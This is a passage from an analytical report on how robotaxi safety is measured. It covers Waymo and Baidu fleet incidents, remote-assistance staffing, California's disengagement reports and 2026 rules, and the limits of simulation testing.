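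If Knudsen judged the speed correctly, the second stop differs from the defect in the recall. The San Antonio car slowed because its software had detected the water. A car that enters at normal speed has probably either missed the water or treated it as shallow, so a fix that made cars stop for water they had recognised as dangerous would not help. In the first stop, the car reached the flooded car park while attempting the kind of manoeuvre that should lead to a minimal risk condition.

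Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. Weather controls would give no warning of such a flood.

The same month, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because its cars had difficulty with flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

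San Francisco flooded on 18 November, and this time Waymo had notice. A spokesperson said the company had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. Waymo suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. Downtown San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain that day, compared with an average of 66 for all of November. Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets.

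Several of the cars in the videos from San Francisco had stopped in or near water and were blocking traffic. Engadget could not tell whether the cars were physically unable to drive through the water or their software had stopped them. If the cars had become more likely to stop, that would be a safer error than driving into a creek, but it would shift some of the harm to other people on the road. These reports are not enough to determine whether Waymo's changes reduced the risk per mile, because nobody outside the company knows how many flooded streets its cars encountered or avoided.

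Waymo acted earlier for the next storms. The Los Angeles Times reported that it paused Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the mayor about the forecast. Pausing service keeps cars from getting stuck, so a long enough pause would give the fleet an excellent flood record regardless of how well its software handles floods.

### How remote assistance works

When a difficulty arises during a trip, the company can turn to a person for help. For example, a robotaxi may come to a lane with three cones across it and a gap on the left, and its software can't determine whether the lane is closed. The car slows or stops and sends a request to an operations centre, with its camera views and usually a reconstruction of the scene. An agent there looks at the images and answers a question ("Is this lane closed?") or suggests a path. The software then checks the suggestion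 against what the car's sensors detect. The car drives the path if it is clear, but should wait if a cyclist has moved into the gap.

J3016 separates remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person at a distance steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Delay matters much more in remote driving. A car at 30 mph travels about 6.7 metres in half a second, so a remote driver with that much delay is responding to the scene as it was several metres back. A remote assistant can take ten seconds to answer a question about cones, because the car is still responsible for avoiding cyclists.

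The software's check can't catch every mistake. If an agent wrongly says that a traffic rule doesn't apply, the car may still follow a physically clear path, as happened when a Waymo agent made an error about a school bus.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven American companies 14 questions about their remote workers. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's agents are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo replied in writing that it has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). It said that agents advise the cars but do not "directly control, steer, or drive" them, and that only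 its US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car. Waymo added that the cars can reject suggestions and that its staff had never remotely moved a robotaxi in American on-road operations, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Some later events don't fit easily with that description. Knudsen said that a customer service agent twice had to reverse her car out of the water in Atlanta in May. In November a San Francisco passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, described half an hour of failed attempts at a flooded junction before staff remotely moved the car into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae. These accounts don't show that Waymo's February statement was false at the time. The response team may have used its power to move a stopped car, or an agent may have suggested a path backwards that the software then drove. A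 passenger in the back seat would have trouble telling the difference, but it matters because it determines whether the automated system or a person got the car out of the water.

### How much help the cars receive

The best early figures came from Cruise, after press reports in November 2023 that its cars depended heavily on remote workers. Cruise told CNBC that its cars received help about every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said the cars received help during 2% to 4% of driving time. Cruise had roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 cars. It also said that cars often sent requests before it was clear they needed help, so its count includes some unneeded help.

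Waymo's figures cover staffing more than requests. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that about 70 agents worldwide, including the Event Response Team, were on duty at any given time in February. Its 3,000 cars were then driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for about 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once.

These numbers give a rough upper limit on how much help the cars could have received. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. If the cars average 15 mph while driving, they take about 267,000 hours to cover four million miles. Agents who were never idle and each helped one car at a time could help the cars for about 4% of that time. The true figure is probably well below that, since any centre that answers quickly has to keep some people waiting for requests.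 But the upper limit is no lower than the figure Vogt gave for Cruise, so we can't conclude from staffing alone that Waymo's cars needed less help.

Seventy agents are too few to remotely drive most of the trips. Their number doesn't show how often requests come in, because 70 agents could handle many short questions or fewer long ones.

Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) published *Remote Backseat Operators*, a report on the replies, at the end of March. It criticised the companies for disclosing too little and found that their safety practices varied widely. The report argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards for a car with nobody at the wheel than for one with a safety driver, who can correct a bad answer.

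### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software was already designed to handle dark traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But a car would occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Requests arrived faster than people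 could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

An invented example shows how a well-staffed service can fail this way. A fleet of 3,000 cars has 70 agents. Each request takes a minute, and each car needs help 1% of the time. About 30 agents are busy on average, and if the requests are independent, the chance that more than 70 cars need help at a given moment is less than one in a billion. Then a power cut in one city affects 500 of the cars, and each of them needs confirmation after every four minutes of driving. The other 2,500 cars still occupy about 25 agents, which leaves 45 for the 500 affected cars.

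If all 500 cars kept moving, they would send 125 requests a minute, but the agents can answer only 45. Cars therefore stop and wait, and a waiting car sends no new requests. The queue settles when about 180 cars are moving and 320 are either waiting or getting an answer, with each request taking about seven minutes from start to finish. This happens even though the agents make no mistakes and the cars behave as designed, because the staffing was sufficient only if the cars needed help at different times.

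In the real event, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic signals. It acknowledged that its delays had added to congestion in some cases, but did not say how many cars had stopped or for how long. City officials sharply criticised the stalled cars, according to Hoodline (2025), a local news site. Waymo eventually suspended service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves, partly to avoid blocking emergency vehicles.

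Waymo responded by sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests for human checks and so shorten the queue. Dropping many of these checks matters little if agents nearly always approved the car's plan, but if they often corrected it, the cars now have less protection at junctions where other drivers are also confused. Waymo gave no figure for how often a human check had prevented a bad decision.

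### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police preliminarily blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to get out. Some passengers spent nearly two hours inside, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

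The cause of the stoppage is uncertain. A column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes it to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. By this account, the cars followed their minimal-risk strategy and stopped where they were, and several rear-end crashes followed. This explanation is plausible but isn't an official finding. Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or how it had fixed it by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

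If the column is right, Wuhan's problem was worse than San Francisco's. San Francisco's cars could still reach remote helpers, who were too busy to answer promptly. In Wuhan, a failed connection would have both stopped the cars and cut off remote help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup. Losing both is then far more likely than if they failed independently. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June requires a car's own system to respond reasonably when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

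FintecDaily reported that Baidu resumed service in Wuhan in August, in suburban districts with simpler roads. Baidu's ODD was narrower than before, as Waymo's was when it resumed service after the San Antonio flood.

### How much of the gap human help hides

If one fleet's cars received remote help every five miles and another's every 5,000, the two fleets could still have equally good crash records, because a request that gets a good answer doesn't lead to a crash. Disengagement reports wouldn't show the difference either, because they cover only testing, and a car that receives advice stays in autonomous mode. A ten-minute wait at a dark junction also appears in neither record unless there is a collision.

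The car's reliance on remote help may not matter to a passenger deciding whether to get in. The service combines software and people, and its crash rate is a fair measure of both together. It would be wrong to treat the car's safety without that help as its true safety, just as it would be odd to judge an airliner's safety without air traffic control.

This matters when somebody uses the crash rate to predict what happens after the combination changes. If Waymo reaches its reported target of 20,000 cars, it will need about 470 agents on duty at any time to keep February's ratio. If it instead keeps the number near 70, each agent will cover about 285 cars. The software will then have far less help available per mile than when it built up its present record, and a good crash rate from 2026 can't show whether it would manage.

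The number of requests for remote help per thousand miles, sorted by cause, would show much that is not public now, including whether agents mostly help with a few familiar problems or handle the long tail of rare ones. Companies would also need to publish how long cars wait for help, how often agents give wrong answers and how often a car stops in a live lane. None of the five public records requires these figures. Cruise disclosed some of them in 2023 only under pressure from press reports, and it stopped carrying passengers before anyone could see whether the figures were improving.

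## Disengagement reports: what they count and what they leave out

Outsiders can't tell how often remote workers help driverless cars in service, but California required companies to report disengagements in testing from 2014 until April 2026. Journalists used the annual reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, which became the industry's best-known score.

### What counted as a disengagement

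California DMV's old rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with nobody at the wheel, the second criterion was that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the system. The rules did not require a report when a driver took over only because a shift had ended.

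Every company with a permit to test on California's public roads had to file a disengagement report, whether or not its cars carried safety drivers. The reporting year ran from December to November. Companies also had to state how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

The latest figures, announced in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), exclude simulation, private roads, testing in other states and systems below Level 3, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The largest omission is all driving under a deployment permit. The rules banned fares during testing and treated a car as deployed once a company charged for rides, so disengagement reports no longer covered a robotaxi once it carried paying passengers. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles in California in the latest year, but by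 February 2026 its national fleet was driving more than that every week.

Measuring the deployment gap takes a figure that exists for both testing and service, and disengagements existed only for testing.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose a Waymo car in San Francisco moves too close to a parked van, and its safety driver takes the wheel. The fields used to describe this invented event come from the DMV's form.

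The entry first records that the car can operate without a driver and that a driver was aboard at the time. The location is "street", chosen from a list that also includes interstate, freeway, highway, rural road and parking facility. The next field lists the test driver as the one who initiated the disengagement. The other options for this field are the technology, a remote operator and a passenger.

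The last item is a description of the cause, including any relevant weather, traffic, roadworks or collision, in language that a non-technical reader can follow. Waymo attributed many of its 2018 disengagements to an "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances", according to *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif* (Matthews, 2019). Apple, which was then testing its own cars, gave causes such as "manual takeover", which describes the disengagement itself.

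If the invented entry used Waymo's wording, a reader would learn that the car did something wrong on a street, but the entry might not mention the van. The rules didn't require companies to report the car's speed, its software version or what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but broke down their mileage only by car and month, so nobody outside a company could work out its rate of disengagements per freeway mile.

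### Miles per disengagement

The table shows the average distance each company's cars drove in testing per reported disengagement. The Waymo figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), and those for 2019 and 2020 come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). The 2023 figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The 2025 figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry.

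| Reporting year (to November) | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | – | – |
| 2018 | about 11,000 | – | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 |
| 2020 | 29,945 (21 disengagements) | 28,520 (27) | 1,627 (63) |
| 2023 | 17,311 (212) | None reported | 177,602 (4) |
| 2025 | 19,234 (174) | Closed | 60,682 (20) |

By Crowe's count, Waymo's figure rose for the sixth year in a row in 2020. Its 2025 figure was about a third lower than in 2020, even though Waymo had by then opened driverless services well beyond Phoenix. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that Waymo's driving got worse just as the company became confident enough to remove the driver in more cities. Consumer Watchdog found that both Waymo and Zoox did better in 2025 than in 2024, so Waymo's figure had recovered somewhat by 2025.

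The number of miles per disengagement depends on which miles are counted. Waymo's 2023 figure uses only the 3.67 million miles it drove with a safety driver. Adding its 1.19 million driverless test miles would raise the figure to about 22,900. The 2025 figures probably leave out driverless testing too. Consumer Watchdog counted only about 4.7 million miles for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro, another robotaxi developer, while the DMV's total for all companies was over nine million.

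Some of the counts are also too small to support firm conclusions. Zoox's 2023 figure is based on four disengagements. If disengagements happen independently, that count is compatible with a true rate from one in 70,000 miles to one in 650,000, so the drop to 60,682 miles per disengagement in 2025 may be partly chance. In 2020 the Chinese company AutoX ranked third in the state with two disengagements in 40,734 miles.

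Cruise reported no disengagements in about 2.65 million test miles in 2023, the same year California took away the company's permits after the San Francisco crash. That record was not evidence that the cars were ready, and The Robot Report warned that zero reports didn't necessarily mean zero disengagements.

### How a better system can score worse

A hypothetical company tests its cars for a million miles a year, on easy suburban streets and in a difficult city centre. In the first year, the cars average one disengagement per 50,000 miles on the easy streets and one per 5,000 in the centre. Over the following year, its engineers halve both rates. The company then opens a paid driverless service on the easy streets, so it moves most of its testing to the centre.

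| | First year: miles | First year: disengagements | Second year: miles | Second year: disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy streets | 900,000 | 18 | 100,000 | 1 |
| City centre | 100,000 | 20 | 900,000 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 38 | 1,000,000 | 91 |
| Miles per disengagement | 26,316 | | 10,989 | |

The system is twice as good everywhere, but its score has fallen by more than half. With a smaller shift towards the centre, the two effects would cancel out and the score would not change. A company could also raise its score by testing on quieter roads, without improving the system.

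This could explain Waymo's decline since 2020. Waymo needs less testing on streets where it already runs a paid service, and it has been adding freeways and new areas. But the reports don't divide the miles by type of road, so they can't show whether this explanation is right. A real deterioration on some kinds of street would produce the same figures.

Companies also decided for themselves what to report. Brad Templeton, a consultant on driverless cars, explained in Robohub that companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers are unnecessary. Waymo therefore replays each takeover in simulation. The replay may show that the driver was overcautious or that another road user was at fault. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous that would have hurt nobody that time, such as drifting out of its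 lane on an empty road. In the worst case, it would have hit something.

The legal definition depended on whether safe operation "requires" a takeover. If one of these replays shows that the car would have driven safely without the takeover, a company can argue that it wasn't required. The Robot Report noted that some companies might report such a takeover and others might not.

A company's choice of which takeovers to report can greatly change its score. Suppose two identical fleets each have 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles, and replays suggest that 20 of each fleet's takeovers prevented something dangerous. A company that reports all 100 scores 1,000 miles per disengagement, while one that reports only the 20 scores 5,000, so the company that reports more looks five times worse. Public rankings therefore gave companies a reason to report fewer takeovers and to prefer safety drivers who waited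 longer before taking over, even though waiting could endanger people near the car.

### Rare situations and ordinary faults

A count of disengagements would reveal more about the long tail if each entry showed whether the situation was rare. The entries mostly describe what the car got wrong, but the same error can occur in common or rare situations. For example, a car can miss an object because of an ordinary software bug or because the object is unusual, such as a mattress in the road.

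Who initiated a disengagement is a weak clue to its cause. The technology initiated 21 of Waymo's 212 disengagements in 2023, or 10%, and 803 of Apple's 3,194, or 25%. Templeton describes most of these disengagements as routine. The software constantly checks itself, and during testing it hands over to the driver when a check fails, even if in service it would handle the problem and carry on. Most of these disengagements therefore probably came from ordinary faults, though a car may also hand over because it has detected something unusual.

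Safety drivers initiated the rest, which are harder to classify. According to Matthews, Waymo's 2018 reports listed reckless behaviour by other road users as the cause of only a handful of disengagements. Waymo had roughly 110 that year, so the share was probably below 10%. Waymo cited unwanted manoeuvres much more often, but some of those may have been responses to unusual scenes that it didn't describe.

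Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, a preprint from researchers at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company Didi, took a more systematic approach. They analysed 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and sorted the critical scenarios into four classes:

- **Abnormal behaviour:** a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road in front of the car.
- **Risky object:** another vehicle overtakes across a double yellow line and has to cut in sharply.
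- **Casual disengagement:** the safety driver takes over although nothing is wrong with the driving.
- **Failure outside the driving policy:** for example, the perception software misses an obstacle, so the planning software never had a chance to avoid it.

They give no number for any class. They write that most disengagements come from failures of the driving policy, the part of the software that decides what the car does, but they don't support this with a count from their own data. Their test sets contain 100 reconstructed cases for each of the first two classes, 2,400 frames of normal driving that stand in for casual disengagements, and 600 simulated frames in which the researchers put rubbish in the car's path. These sizes reflect the design of the experiment and don't show how often each kind of disengagement happened on the road.

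The researchers trained a model on the traffic that the driving policy had met in its own training. For each nearby road user, the model generates 1,000 possible movements over the next second. If the model gives the real movement a probability below 0.01%, the program marks it as outside what the policy learned in training. The program treats the earliest marked moment before the takeover as the likely start of the problem. If there is no such moment, it classes the takeover as casual. The program correctly found no cause in 92.5% of the normal-driving frames.

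In one case, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up. In another, it predicted that a car would stay in its lane, but the car pulled out to overtake. Neither movement had come up in the policy's simulated training, though any driver in Beijing will have seen both many times. Many disengagements that seem to come from rare situations may therefore come from gaps in training on fairly common events.

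The study also included a small test of whether a fix carries over to similar cases. After training on less than 5% of the cases in each of the first two classes, using the causes the program had identified, the policy got through 82% of the test cases with pedestrians and cyclists and 81% of those with overtaking cars. A policy trained on plain replays of the same takeovers got through 55% and 58%. So one fix can cover many variations of a type, at least in simulation. The researchers didn't test whether training on pedestrians also helped with overtaking cars, which would bear more directly on Koopman's argument about the tail.

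Treating the moment of takeover as the start of the problem brought almost no improvement, because the policy had usually gone wrong earlier. The Californian entries can also miss the cause if they are based on the last seconds before takeover, which the safety driver sees best.

### Misleading, but the only public score

Most companies, including those with the best figures, said the reports were misleading. Crowe reported that when the 2020 figures came out, Waymo wrote that they had "limited value" for judging its system or distinguishing it from others. Waymo argued that because it was testing different vehicles and software with different aims, the rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance". Cruise had also called the reports misleading, but that year it published a blog post celebrating its rate of one disengagement per 28,520 miles, with none in the last three months.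 The DMV itself said the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

Crowe's answer was that without a standard way to evaluate driverless cars, this was the best information available. That argument has considerable merit, because nobody else required every company testing in the state to publish its mileage and takeovers on one form. The reports also showed differences between companies that were too large for reporting habits alone to explain easily. In 2020, Toyota's test cars had a disengagement every 2.4 miles and Waymo's had one every 29,945.

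Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so its miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646. Consumer Watchdog called it frightening that Uber would use Nuro's technology for robotaxis after such results. The counts are big enough to rule out chance, but Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi for San Francisco, and harder testing could have produced the same fall as worse software. The figures were good grounds for asking Nuro what had changed. Waymo's objection is right to the extent that outsiders couldn't work out the answer from the figures alone.

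### What California requires now

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine reasons and are less closely linked to safety than the other measures under discussion (*Final Statement of Reasons*). It now collects reports of several narrower kinds of event.

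| What companies report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Paid driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that led a person to take over | Monthly | – | – |
| Immobilisations | – | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must also send the DMV the full federal report on every crash in California that NHTSA's order covers. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, which was late August 2026 at the earliest.

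The successor to the disengagement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which the 2026 version of California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company must report the time, coordinates and cause of each one that leads a safety driver to take over, regardless of what simulations predict would have happened without the takeover. Companies therefore no longer have the discretion that simulated replays used to give them over what to report.

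The word "malfunction" gives companies back some discretion over what they report. A test car might head for a lane that a work crew has closed, and the safety driver steers away, even though every component works and the software runs as designed. This was a disengagement under the old definition because safety required the takeover, but under the new one a company might say that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV probably wants such cases reported, since its definition includes degraded performance and its list of causes includes construction, weather and the actions of other road users. But on a narrow reading, the rule leaves out mistakes made without any equipment fault, which are what Koopman means by edge cases.

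The DMV also overstates how broad the old measure was. It wrote that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", but the old definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The agency could have kept that definition and banned companies from using simulation to filter the results.

Hard braking is easier to define. A company reports any braking that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. The report gives the type of object that triggered the braking, and the options include "no recognized object", so the reports should show when cars brake for nothing. The rule applies only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, which leaves out many city streets. The DMV had planned to ask for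 everything that contributed to each event, which would have helped outsiders sort events by type, but it dropped the plan after companies complained about the work.

Immobilisations are the most useful addition. These are, broadly, cases where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to get it moving. The company must report where and when the car stopped, for how long, and how somebody moved it. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from its fleet were stuck within 50 metres. Cars that stop together because of a flood or a power cut should therefore appear in the reports as a cluster.

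The California DMV requires the same details from paid driverless services, along with their miles. If the DMV publishes the reports, outsiders may be able for the first time to compare one kind of failure per mile in driverless testing and in driverless service. The comparison will still be limited because companies don't divide their miles by type of road. It will also leave out a car that waits ten minutes for remote advice and then drives on without anyone having to move it.

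The San Francisco flood of 18 November 2026 will be an early test. Waymo's fourth-quarter report should list any car that staff had to move and how many minutes it was stuck. It still won't include how many flooded streets the cars handled well.

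## What simulation and closed courses cover and miss

Disengagement reports cover only what test cars happened to encounter on public roads. In a simulator or on a closed course, engineers can create a rare situation on purpose and repeat it as often as they like. The benefit depends on whether someone thinks of the situation and how closely the recreated version matches the real one.

### One pedestrian in six kinds of test

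Suppose a test car was passing a parked delivery van at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) when a pedestrian stepped out from behind it. The car braked and nobody was hurt. Engineers have since changed how the software drives around parked vans, and they want to know what the new version would do in the same situation.

In log replay, the recorded pedestrian steps out at the same moment whatever the new software does. If the car still reaches the van at about the same time, the test shows whether it would brake soon enough.

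In a scripted scenario, engineers write the event themselves, choosing how fast the pedestrian walks, how far the van sticks out and how late the pedestrian appears. Ten values for each of these make 1,000 versions, enough to find the point at which the car can no longer stop. But if the pedestrian walks at a steady pace in every version, none will include a pedestrian who sees the car, hesitates and turns back.

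In reactive simulated traffic, a program controls the pedestrian and the other drivers and makes them respond to the car. Such a test can reveal side effects, such as a rear-end collision when the car brakes hard to avoid the pedestrian.

All of these tests can skip perception by giving the planning software the exact position of every object. Sensor simulation produces the camera images and lidar readings that the car would receive, so it could show that the perception software misses a pair of legs visible under the van. Engineers can draw the street with computer graphics or reconstruct a real one from recordings. A reconstruction looks best near the original route and becomes unreliable in places the cameras didn't record.

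A generative world model can fill in those places. It is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes look and how they change as the car moves. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) announced one that adapts Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can alter a scene by typing a description, moving the road users or changing how the car drives. They could rerun the van scene at dusk or in snow, or dress the pedestrian as a T. rex, which is one of Waymo's examples. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

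On a closed course, a real car approaches a real van and staff pull a dummy out from behind it. This is the only test on this list that involves real brakes and tyres. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second later than in the simulator, the car travels another 1.1 metres, which could be enough to hit somebody. But staff have to reset the scene after every run, so they can stage far fewer versions than they could simulate, and a dummy doesn't look up and hesitate as a person might. Closed courses may therefore be most useful for checking the simulator. Engineers can stage a few versions, simulate the same ones and see whether the car stops in the same place.

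### Situations that never reach the simulator

Simulated tests can leave out rare situations that people already know about. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to list rare situations from their own driving experience, which produced about 80 types. The researchers then removed types that their simulator couldn't easily represent, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, which left just over 50. The tests therefore omitted up to 30 of the listed types, as well as any that the annotators hadn't thought of.

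Quality checks can remove rare situations too. Ghosh and colleagues kept a construction-zone scene only if the simulator scored the human driver's original route above 90 out of 100. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 passed. Many of the others presumably contained the reconstruction errors the check was meant to find. But the simulator also deducts points for hard braking and near misses, even when the driver was avoiding someone else's mistake. Real drives from a separate set of difficult scenes scored 85, so a typical one would have failed.

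Generative models remove some of these limits because engineers can ask for scenes that no car has recorded, but engineers still have to choose the right scenes. Waymo's announcement in February 2026 included a simulated cul-de-sac under still flood water, which would not have tested the fault in the recall because that fault occurred on faster roads. Nobody outside Waymo knows which other floods it had simulated before the San Antonio incident that April. Waymo's validation also missed a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses, which emerged only in service.

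Some failures appear only when many cars are simulated together. Simulating one car at a dark junction would not have revealed the San Francisco gridlock of December 2025, because the queue for remote help formed when many cars needed it at once. To find that problem in advance, engineers would have had to simulate the power cut, the fleet and the people answering the cars' requests together.

### How realistic simulated road users are

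Waymo runs a public challenge that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. A program receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generates many possible versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users. Software then uses those versions to calculate how probable the real movements were. It does this for nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object and leaving the road, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions have extra weight because they are safety-critical.

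Lu, Zhu and Wang, who entered their own model in the 2025 challenge, report the scores below in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (2026).

| Traffic model | Movement | Interaction | Use of the road | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant speed and direction | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.399 |
| Lu and colleagues' steerable model | 0.473 | 0.748 | 0.809 | 0.715 |
| Best model listed (SMART-R1) | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.919 | 0.786 |
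| Real recorded traffic | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.833 |

Real traffic scores less than 1 because the scoring software pools each road user's speeds and distances over time, so even a perfect copy spreads its probability over several values. The real-traffic score comes from a 2024 paper and may not match the 2025 scoring exactly. If it does, the best model's score is about 89% of the way from the constant-motion score to the real-traffic score. SUMO, a simulator that moves traffic by hand-written rules, scored 0.653 in the 2024 edition, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

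These are good scores for ordinary traffic, but they measure little of a model's rare behaviour. If one scene in 10,000 included a pedestrian dashing out, and a model could never produce that, its overall score would fall by at most 0.0001. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the official evaluation also covers only some road users and favours those with long recordings. It may therefore leave out a pedestrian seen only briefly between two vans. A higher score also does not guarantee fewer unrealistic crashes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the traffic model with the highest score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than one that scored 0.725.

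Engineers who want to test against an impatient pedestrian or a timid driver need a model whose behavior they can adjust, and most of the top models in the challenge don't allow this. When Lu and colleagues set an early version of their adjustable model to make drivers slower, 76% of the drivers practically stopped. The final version kept 95% of real speeds, but stronger settings made more of the simulated drivers stall.

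Gu and colleagues had a language model control each pedestrian. It could follow instructions such as running for a bus, and in a subset of scenarios the simulated people completed the intended behaviour 89% of the time. But they walked at an average of 2.04 metres per second, compared with 0.97 in the recordings. Instructions to run may explain part of the difference. The model also made a new decision only every two seconds, whereas a real pedestrian who saw a car coming could jump back much sooner. A car at 11 metres per second covers 22 metres in two seconds.

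### How closely simulated sensor data match real data

To test their reconstructions, Ghosh and colleagues left out every tenth frame of each dashcam video, rendered it from the other frames and compared the result with the real image. Their best version had an average error per pixel equivalent to roughly 8% of the full brightness range. The error was about 10% for the vertical panels that channel traffic through construction zones. Better depth information made cones look noticeably more realistic. The scenes came from a single forward-facing camera, so companies with several cameras and lidar can probably do better.

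Pixel error is an indirect measure, because perception software may be unaffected by a large error in the sky but fail because of a small one on a cone. Engineers could measure the effect directly by running the same driving software on a real drive and on its simulated copy, then comparing what it detects and does. Waymo's announcement shows simulated scenes but gives no such comparison. It would be hardest to make for the strangest scenes. Waymo can simulate lidar readings from an elephant but presumably has few real ones to compare them with.

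Training experiments provide some indirect evidence that the difference between simulated and real images matters. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) generated difficult scenes in a graphics-based simulator and added them to the training data of a conventional driving model. Its planning error on difficult real scenes fell by only about 1%. They then built a model on a large language model and gave it the camera geometry and a label marking each scene as real or simulated. With these changes, the error fell by 48%. The conventional model should have gained more if simulated scenes were interchangeable with real ones. But the simulated roads and traffic also differed from the real ones, so the images may not have been the only cause. Because the study concerned learning from simulation, a company testing a release in simulation would have to establish separately that a pass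 there predicts a pass on the road.

### When the car departs from the recording

Log replay becomes less valid as soon as the new software drives differently from the recording. Suppose it slows the car from 11 to 9 metres per second three seconds before a pedestrian steps out. The replayed pedestrian still steps out at the recorded moment, but the car is six metres further back, so the software passes easily. A real pedestrian might have responded to the slower car by waiting or choosing a different gap.

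Log replay can also produce crashes that would never happen on the road. If a recorded driver was following 15 metres behind at 11 metres per second and the test car now drives more slowly than it did in the log, the recorded driver won't brake and will hit it from behind after 7.5 seconds.

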